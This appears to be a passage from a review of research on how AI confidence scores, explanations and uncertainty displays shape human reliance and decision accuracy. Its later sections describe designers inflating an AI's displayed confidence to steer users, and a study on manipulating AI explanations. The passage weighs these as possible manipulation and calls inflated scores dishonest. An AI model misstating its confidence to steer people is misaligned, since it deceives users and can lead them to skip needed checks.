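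The simulated AI came in a calibrated and an overconfident version. For both, the researchers drew the displayed score c at random between 50% and 95%. The calibrated AI was then right with probability c. For the overconfident one, they drew a second, hidden probability between 50% and c, with values near c the most likely, and used that to decide whether the answer was right. On average this gives

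accuracy at displayed score c = (0.5 + 2c) / 3

An answer shown at 80% was therefore right about 70% of the time, and the inflation grew with the score.

When a participant's trust was 4 or lower, the AI added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation in advance. The researchers tested each kind separately with both versions of the AI.

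When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 10% to 19%, depending on the task and the AI. The improvement was largest with the overconfident AI, which also produced the most moments of low trust. Under-reliance was also the problem that remained after the warning in the photograph experiment, where people who knew about the AI's overconfidence rejected too much correct advice. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% and raised accuracy by 8% to 20%.

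These figures cover only disagreements at moments when trust was low or high. They may overstate the method's benefit, because an explanation can change a participant's trust and therefore which later questions are counted. The results for all disagreements, which avoid this problem, mostly pointed the same way, but the improvements were smaller and the researchers did not test them for statistical significance.

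The effect of explanations depended on when people saw them. When trust in the overconfident AI was high, participants who saw reasons for doubt with every answer did worse than those who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine such reasons less closely when they always appear. The doctors made worse decisions when they always saw supporting explanations.

Even without an explanation, a forced ten-second pause before the final decision reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust. At moments of low trust, showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The message was also untrue, since the AI did no extra reasoning. The researchers tested these delays, and the combination of both kinds of explanation, only with calibrated AIs.

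A further test used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. When trust was low or high, participants made the right decision 67.8% of the time with adaptive explanations and 58.4% of the time without them.

Outside the laboratory, the method is hard to use because users do not report their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's record and the participant's answers instead, but their best estimates correlated with reported trust at only about 0.5. Estimating trust would probably be even harder without outcome feedback.

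### Showing which parts of an answer are uncertain

An interface can also show which parts of an answer are uncertain, so that users know what to check. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, and one saw a single percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage. The last group saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

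| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 65.7% |
| For each word | 89% | 57% | 64.8% |
| For each argument | 82% | 52% | 64.6% |
| For the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 61.7% |

Word-level highlighting made people agree with the AI about six points more often whether it was right or wrong, so it made them more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. The highlighting reflects the probability the model assigned to each word, and a model can assign a high probability to every word of a false sentence. A false passage with little red highlighting may therefore look as if someone has checked it.

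The diagram did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who were shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Their accuracy did not fall significantly. Less checking could do more harm where a quick search reliably finds the right answer.

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, although with 48 people in each group the experiment could have missed a change of several points. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the uncertainty uncalibrated, to reflect what current systems might show. They suggest the model's overconfidence may be one reason the displays did not help.

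That explanation does not fit the whole-answer percentages well. The displayed uncertainty was 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the four right ones. Someone who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have judged five of these seven answers correctly (71%) without opening any links. Seven answers are too few to show much about the model in general, but the percentages were useful on these questions and people still did no better with them. Several participants complained that they could not tell how the system had arrived at its figures, which may be why they gave them little weight.

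Word-level highlighting also did poorly in the experiment by Bo and colleagues, where it had the smallest effect on reliance of the three measures tested and worsened people's opinion of the AI. Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which may explain why highlighting did not make them more trusting.

### Correcting the score before display

A developer who knows that an AI shows 80% when it is right 70% of the time can show 70% instead. The first photograph experiment provides the best evidence that this helps. People's accuracy rose 4.7 points more when the average score was 70% than when it was 80%, while the warning and feedback added less than one point.

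The usual way to correct confidence scores is to collect past answers, measure how often the AI was right at each score, and replace the score with that rate. One version, isotonic regression, never reverses the order of two scores, though it may make them equal. It can therefore bring scores closer to the AI's actual accuracy, but it cannot make an uninformative score informative. The past answers also have to be to similar questions, because a model's calibration varies from task to task.

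One experiment seems to show that correcting a model's calibration makes no difference to users. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) used isotonic regression to recalibrate models that predicted rain and loan repayment. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. In the rain task, 150 people in five groups rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the loan task, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve each loan. Recalibration changed neither people's trust nor the correlation between the predictions and their ratings.

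But correlation is a poor test of calibration, because it measures whether people's ratings rise and fall with the predictions and doesn't change if every prediction shifts by the same amount. Suppose a model's probabilities of repayment are all ten points too high, so loan officers approve too many bad loans. Lowering the probabilities could improve their decisions without changing the correlation. The bonus that participants in the loan task earned for good decisions would have been a better measure, but Nizri and colleagues compared the displays only on trust and correlation.

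They also tested a further adjustment based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. According to the theory, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are, and low ones as higher. If p is the stated probability, the probability that people act on is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers took γ = 0.71 from an earlier survey of Americans. At that value, people treat 80% as about 68%. The adjustment reverses this by showing more extreme numbers. Under the researchers' approximate formula, a calibrated 80% is shown as 94%, and 20% as 13%.

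Applying this to the corrected predictions raised the correlation significantly in both tasks. Part of the increase may come from the wider spread of the numbers, since people have more reason to vary their ratings when predictions range from 13% to 94% than when they range from 20% to 80%. Nizri and colleagues tried to rule this out with a group that saw similar numbers followed by random outcomes, and the correlation in that group was lower. But those participants saw the outcome after every prediction and could have learned to ignore the numbers, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of the wider spread. In any case, following a prediction more closely improves a decision only if the prediction is reliable.

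Even a perfectly calibrated score can mislead a user who combines it with her own judgment. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance that a card drawn from a pile will be red. Half the piles with this score are 70% red and half are 50% red, so the score is calibrated. If the few cards she can see happen to be redder in the 50% piles, she will be more confident of red in the piles where it is less likely. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, an earlier theoretical paper, proves that in some situations a rational user with calibrated scores will always make worse decisions than she could have made.

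*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proposes multicalibration as a remedy, which here means correcting the scores separately for cases where users are more and less sure of themselves. An outcome shown as 60% likely should then occur 60% of the time at each level of user confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested this with 703 people in a card game like the one above. Data from 302 of them were used to fit the correction, and the rest played in four groups of about 100. Participants saw 21 of 65 cards, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw the AI's calibrated probability, and guessed again.

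In one group, the game chose the visible cards so that people's impressions clashed with the AI's scores in this way. Correcting the scores raised the share of best possible final guesses by about two percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong in rounds where people's first guess had been the best one, and weak in the others. In groups whose visible cards did not create the clash, people recovered from a poor first guess at least 15 percentage points more often, but they had also seen different cards, so only the two-point gain measures the effect of changing the scores. The method requires data on how sure users are before they see the AI's answer, which most products do not collect.

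### Hiding the score

If a developer cannot correct a score, the remaining option is to hide it. Li and colleagues mention this but object that users would lose the benefits of seeing the AI's uncertainty. How much they would lose depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. In the photograph experiment, the score apparently did not separate them at all, so users would have lost nothing if every score had been replaced with a statement that the AI is right 70% of the time.

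Hiding a more informative score helps some users and hurts others. In the earlier worked example, hiding the overconfident AI's scores and stating its overall accuracy would amount to showing 55% on every question. Compared with taking the inflated scores at face value, a user who is right 85% of the time when working alone would gain 7.5 points, while one who is right 65% of the time would lose 2.5.

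This assumes that the user learns the AI's overall accuracy. If the score is hidden and nothing replaces it, she may assume the AI is confident in its answer, as people did with plain statements about capital cities. Hiding the score would at least stop it from influencing her confidence in her own answers, an effect that Li and colleagues measured in a later experiment.

No experiment seems to have given people the same AI answers with and without an inflated score and also established how inflated the score was. The closest is Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, in which some people saw one percentage for the whole answer and others saw none. The group without a percentage was four points more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

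## Can a miscalibrated display lead to better decisions?

A miscalibrated display can lead to better decisions under some conditions. In the main experiment on this question, people's answers became more accurate when researchers inflated an AI's confidence scores. The AI was better at the tasks than the participants, who had given its uninflated scores too little weight. But inflation harms users who know more than the AI about some of the questions, and designers can get much of the benefit without misleading users.

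### Scores fitted to the user

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for the confidence display that would help people most, whether or not it was calibrated. Participants answered 32 either-or questions on one of four tasks: dating a painting, naming the US city in a photograph, spotting sarcasm in online comments, or judging a person's income from census data. They used a single slider to mark their answer and how sure they were, saw the AI's position on the same slider, and could then move their own. They read that the AI was about 80% accurate, but never learned which answers were right. The "AI" was the average response of earlier participants.

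| Task | People alone | People after honest advice | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Income | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

On every task, people would have done better on average by always copying the AI's answer. Instead, they left the slider where it was on about half the questions.

Using these 7,871 responses from 246 people, the researchers trained two small neural networks. One estimates the chance that a person will move the slider at all, and the other estimates how far. The researchers then searched for the change to the AI's scores that would get the best final answers from these simulated people. If A is the log-odds of the AI's original probability, the new display is

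g(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−sign(A) · (α|A| + β)))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the score stays the same. A larger α makes scores rise faster, and β sets the minimum score the AI shows for its answer, which is 73% when β = 1. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends or the order of the scores. The best setting had a large β, so it mainly removed scores near 50%. The search for that setting rewarded confidence in right answers as well as accuracy.

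The researchers tested the new display on 200 other Americans, 50 for each task, who saw either the original scores or the inflated ones. Stanford HAI's article *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) reports accuracy gains of about 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. In a further test of 100 people in Britain, the inflated scores raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. Across both countries, the gain in accuracy was unlikely to be due to chance alone (p = 0.009). The figures for single tasks are much less certain, because only about 25 people saw each display in each task.

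### What the inflation corrected

According to Stanford HAI, people often changed their responses when the AI showed 80% to 90% confidence, but tended to ignore its advice at 60% to 70%. Inflating the displayed confidence moved more of the advice into the range that people took seriously. This also gave wrong advice more influence, but most of the advice was right.

Inflating the confidence scores may have helped partly because it corrected other errors in the set-up. Participants read that the AI was about 80% accurate, which understated its accuracy by 10 points on paintings and more than 7 on cities, the two tasks where inflation helped most. The original scores were also only roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074. They were averages of many people's probabilities, which are often too close to 50%, and if that was true here, some of the inflation made the scores better calibrated.

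A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that overconfidence was not essential. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave 100 people the painting task with one of four displays. One display showed every answer as halfway between "unsure" and certain (equivalent to 75% confidence), and another showed every answer as nearly certain (97.5%).

| Display | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Rise, adjusted for first responses |
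|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 69.0% | 79.2% | 19.0 points |
| Inflated scores | 69.9% | 82.7% | 28.5 points |
| Always 75% | 63.2% | 79.8% | 26.5 points |
| Always 97.5% | 70.3% | 81.5% | 29.1 points |

The adjusted rises are larger than the simple ones because they give equal weight to every range of first responses, including the rarer ones where people were confidently wrong. With about 25 people per display, the differences between displays are imprecise. A constant 75% is 15 points too low for an AI that is right 90% of the time, and it gave people no information about which answers to doubt, yet it seems to have helped almost as much as the inflated scores. On this task, people apparently gained from following the AI more often, and any display without low scores encouraged that.

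### Who gains and who loses

Whether inflating an AI's confidence score improves decisions depends on how the user interprets the score. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of a set of questions, and the developer can display either 70% or an inflated 80%. Some users take the score at face value. Others discount it, following the AI only when its score is more than ten points above their own chance of being right. The table gives each user's accuracy on these questions.

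| User's own accuracy | How she reads the score | Honest 70% | Inflated 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% on every question | Discounts it by ten points | 65% | 70% |
| 65% on every question | At face value | 70% | 70% |
| 75% on half, 55% on half | Discounts it by ten points | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 75% on half, 55% on half | At face value | 72.5% | 70% |

The user in the top row makes better decisions because the inflation in the score exactly offsets how much she discounts it. The user in the bottom row does worse because she knows which half of the questions she is good at, and the inflated score leads her to give up her own answers on those too. A developer who shows everyone the same score helps one user and harms the other, and can't tell which is which without data on how they behave.

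The size of the AI's lead over people explains much of the conflict between the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues and the photograph experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, where confidence scores ten points too high cut people's gain from the AI by two fifths. Both studies asked people to identify American cities, but the AI was five points more accurate than people working alone in the photograph experiment and 17 points more accurate in the other study. The larger the AI's lead, the fewer correct answers people have to lose by following it. In simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the estimated gain from inflating confidence was also larger for a more accurate AI, rising from 0.7 points when the AI was right 75% of the time to 3.1 points when it was right 85% of the time.

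### What happens when users learn?

Dhuliawala and colleagues object that the study did not follow users over time, which Vodrahalli and colleagues concede. Their model assumes that people respond to the scores the same way throughout, and participants got no feedback to learn from.

Users who learn that a score is inflated may discount it more, and the developer would then have to inflate it further. If users remove about half of the inflation, as they did in the experiment by Zonca and colleagues, a developer who wants them to read a score as ten points higher must raise it by twenty. A calibrated score of 70% would be shown as 90%, but one of 85% would have to be shown as 105%. Because scores can't exceed 100%, the high ones would bunch together just below it, and users could no longer tell them apart.

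The objection is weaker when users rarely find out whether the AI was right. Even with feedback on every answer, a user needs about 110 answers to reliably detect a ten-point error in the displayed confidence. Inflated confidence could therefore keep improving decisions for a long time, but only because users could not check it.

Fregosi and colleagues, who tested confidence labels on logic puzzles, warn that a benefit found on easy tasks may not carry over to demanding ones, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. People working alone solved few of the puzzles, so they had few right answers to lose by following the AI. Based on the earlier estimates of how people responded to each label, changing a "low" label to "high" would have added about 33 right answers per 100 cases where the AI was right and removed about 5 per 100 where it was wrong. This calculation is rough because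 the labels went with different puzzles, but it suggests that difficulty alone does not make inflation harmful. Whether users would have answered correctly without the AI matters more. Experts often would, and Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test any.

### Is it manipulation?

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* raises the question of whether steering people with altered scores is manipulation. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that "in our experiments, the AI can mislead the user", and say they are not proposing the method for practical use. But they describe the altered score as a possible "nudge" that helps people understand what a probability means, and argue that developers could use the method if they had an accurate enough model of people's behaviour. James Zou, the senior author, told Stanford HAI that some errors are inevitable because a fallible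 person makes the final decision, and that even a perfectly calibrated AI can't prevent them if people ignore its advice.

That reply shows that honest scores also have drawbacks, but an inflated score is still dishonest. An AI that shows 80% when it is right 70% of the time misstates its error rate, whereas a nudge such as putting fruit at the front of a canteen tells nobody anything false. Inflating scores would probably also stop working if users knew about it. In the second photograph experiment, people followed the overconfident AI much less often after a warning and some feedback.

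A false percentage can also do harm outside the decision for which the developer chose it. For example, if accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as having to check it, the user should check any answer that is less than 90% likely to be right. If the AI shows 92% for answers that are right 82% of the time, she will skip checks she should make, even if the same inflation improves her accuracy when all mistakes are equally bad. A doctor might also repeat the false number to a patient.

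A developer with a good model of how people respond to confidence scores could also use it to get them to accept more recommendations, whether or not they benefit. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) applies the same technique to an AI's explanations.

When people underuse good advice, the developer could tell them how accurate it is. For the painting task, the developer could truthfully say, "This AI is right on 90% of these questions, and people working alone are right on 64%." Vodrahalli and colleagues did not compare inflated confidence scores with such a statement, so their results do not show that the false scores were necessary.

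Another option that doesn't misstate the AI's confidence is to let the AI make some of the decisions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had people judge whether statements were true with the help of calibrated AI probabilities. When the AI was confident, people would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases and have people decide the rest after seeing its exact probability. When people had to make every decision, showing the exact probability was again the best of the designs they considered, and a display with only three levels did about as well. They did not consider probabilities that users wrongly believe to be calibrated, so they did not test inflated confidence directly.

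They also found that people gave about the right weight to the AI but too much to their own impressions. If people usually ignore good advice for this reason, an inflated score offsets their overconfidence with an error in the other direction. Showing users how often they are right would address that overconfidence more directly.

### Calibrated scores that still mislead

Even a perfectly calibrated score can keep a rational user from making the best decisions. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, mentioned in the previous section, proves this. Its proof starts from a small example, shown here with numbers added. A user must answer "yes" or "no", and the table gives the true chance that "yes" is right for each of six combinations. These are equally common, and no others occur.

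| User's own confidence in "yes" | AI shows 53% | AI shows 60% | AI shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | – | – |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. For instance, when it shows 60%, "yes" is right 80% of the time in half the cases and 40% of the time in the other half, or 60% overall. The user's confidence is sensible too, since "yes" is right more often when she feels surer of it. The best policy is to say "yes" where the table shows 80% and "no" where it shows 40%, which is right 70% of the time.

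But that policy would seem absurd to her. When the AI shows 60%, she would have to say "yes" if she is moderately confident and "no" if she is highly confident. A rational user, as the paper defines one, never becomes less willing to say "yes" as her own confidence or the AI's rises. Such a user can reach at most 66.7%. This still beats working alone (63.3%) or always following the AI (60%), so the score helps her, but less than it could. The theorem establishes that infinitely many such cases exist, but not that they are common.

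The paper's remedy is a condition called human alignment. If h is the user's confidence in "yes" and b is the AI's, then

P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

A rational user can reach the best policy if "yes" never becomes less likely to be correct when her confidence in it and the AI's both rise or stay the same. If the probability of "yes" does fall in such cases, but never by more than α, she can still come within 2.5α of the best policy's accuracy. For example, if it falls by at most 2 percentage points, she can come within 5 points of that accuracy.

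Alignment depends only on the order of the scores, so an AI can be badly calibrated and perfectly aligned. The formula of Vodrahalli and colleagues preserves that order, so it doesn't change alignment. For the same reason, ordinary recalibration can't repair a misaligned score. Multicalibration can, because it takes the user's own confidence into account. In the example, it would show a highly confident user 40% instead of 60%.

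The paper tests the idea on 15,063 predictions by 471 people across the same four tasks. Scores for the city photographs were almost perfectly aligned, while those for income had the worst violations of alignment. The city task was also the only one in which people with advice distinguished the two possible answers better than the AI alone. This fits the theory, but the tasks differed in many other ways.

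The later card game by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, described in the previous section, varied alignment directly. Among the three groups shown uncorrected scores, the misaligned group had the lowest ECE (0.036, against 0.055 and 0.090), yet its members recovered least often from a poor first guess. Correcting that group's scores cut the largest alignment violation from 0.20 to 0.12 but hardly changed the ECE. A developer who relied on ECE would therefore have chosen the misaligned display and seen little benefit from correcting it.

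The theorem explains only part of this result. The best accuracy a rational user could have reached was nearly the same in every group, but people's actual accuracy differed more. Alignment may therefore help users more by bringing them closer to the best achievable accuracy than by raising it.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to think that a miscalibrated display can lead to better decisions. Suppose a user has four levels of confidence and an AI can show 100 different scores. Without alignment, she may have to learn the right decision separately for each of the 400 combinations. With alignment, she needs only four cut-offs, one for each level of her own confidence. If the user has |H| confidence levels and the AI has |B|, then without alignment the expected total loss over T decisions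 from not yet knowing the best policy grows at least as fast as √(|H| · |B| · T) in the worst case. With perfect alignment, an algorithm can keep this loss to the order of √(|H| · T · log T), which does not depend on the number of possible AI scores.

The learner in these proofs is an algorithm that finds out the right answer after every decision. People may learn differently. But the participants who corrected for an AI's overconfidence in the experiment with coloured dots also seem to have done so by finding a cut-off, which is just as easy to learn when every score is ten points too high.

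### When a less accurate AI helps more

Discrimination, the ability of the scores to separate right answers from wrong ones, can matter more than the AI's accuracy. Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a 2025 conference paper, work out how much. They assume an ideal user who knows how accurate the AI is at each score and follows it whenever that is above her own accuracy. If she is right with probability h on every question and the AI with probability m, together they are right with probability

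h · [m · Φ(r) + (1 − m) · Φ(r + d)] + m · [1 − Φ(r)]

r = [ln(h / (1 − h)) − ln(m / (1 − m))] / d − d/2

Here d is the distance between the AI's average score for right answers and its average score for wrong ones, measured in standard deviations of the log-odds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The part multiplied by h covers the questions where the user keeps her own answer, and the rest covers those where she follows the AI and it is right. The AUROC equals Φ(d/√2).

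The table uses the formula to compare two AIs with plausible levels of discrimination.

| User's accuracy alone | With an AI that is right 75% of the time, AUROC 0.55 | With an AI that is right 70% of the time, AUROC 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| 70% | 75.1% | 77.7% |
| 85% | 85.0% | 86.4% |

The weakest user should choose the more accurate AI, because she will follow it almost every time. The other two do better with the less accurate one, because they can use its scores to decide when to overrule it. To check the formula, Li and Steyvers simulated 4,000 pairings of people with image-recognition models, using real answers from both. The predicted and simulated accuracies correlated at 0.92, though the people in these pairings never saw any advice.

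*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) then tested 110 real users. In each of 100 rounds, they judged which colour was most common in a three-second animation of dots, saw the answer and confidence of one of five AIs, and revised their own answer. They learned the right answer after each round. The last column applies the formula to each group's accuracy before it saw the AI's answer.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal user who is equally sure every time |
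|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People with the 55% AI ended up more accurate than people with any 66% AI whose AUROC was 0.89 or lower. Every group came within about four points of the ideal user. Participants could have beaten that benchmark, because they were surer of some answers than of others and could have used their own confidence too.

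The experiment shows that good discrimination can make up for lower accuracy. But its AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.714 that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had on geometry conjectures, so it exaggerates how much accuracy a developer could give up in exchange. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, all of whom received constant feedback. Without feedback, users may not learn where the cut-off is.

The opinion article *Metacognitive sensitivity* (Lee, Pruitt and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that measures of discrimination will be critical to deciding when to trust an AI. It notes that people's trust often rises with the AI's confidence even when its answers are inaccurate. People can't tell from an overall accuracy figure or a low calibration error when this is happening.

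### Which property matters when

The formula for the ideal user includes the AI's accuracy and its discrimination, d, but not the general level of its scores. Adding the same amount to every score in log-odds leaves d unchanged, so a user who has learned what the scores mean can decide just as well. Calibration matters because most users have not learned this. It matters most when people see only a few answers or rarely find out which were right, and when their own accuracy lies between the AI's real accuracy and the score it shows. In those cases the developer should correct the scores before displaying them.

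Ordinary rescaling cannot fix poor discrimination because it leaves the scores in the same order. According to Li and Steyvers, better discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training. A correction that uses new information, such as the type of question, can also help because it can reorder the scores.

Discrimination helps some users more than others. It helps little when someone should accept nearly every answer, like the participants who dated paintings with an AI that was right 90% of the time. As AI improves, more users will be in that position. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o in their fact-checking experiment, the best division of work between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. It would still leave some statements to people. Discrimination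 helps most when users are about as accurate as the AI but make mistakes on different questions. Alignment also matters to these users, because they must combine the AI's confidence with their own.
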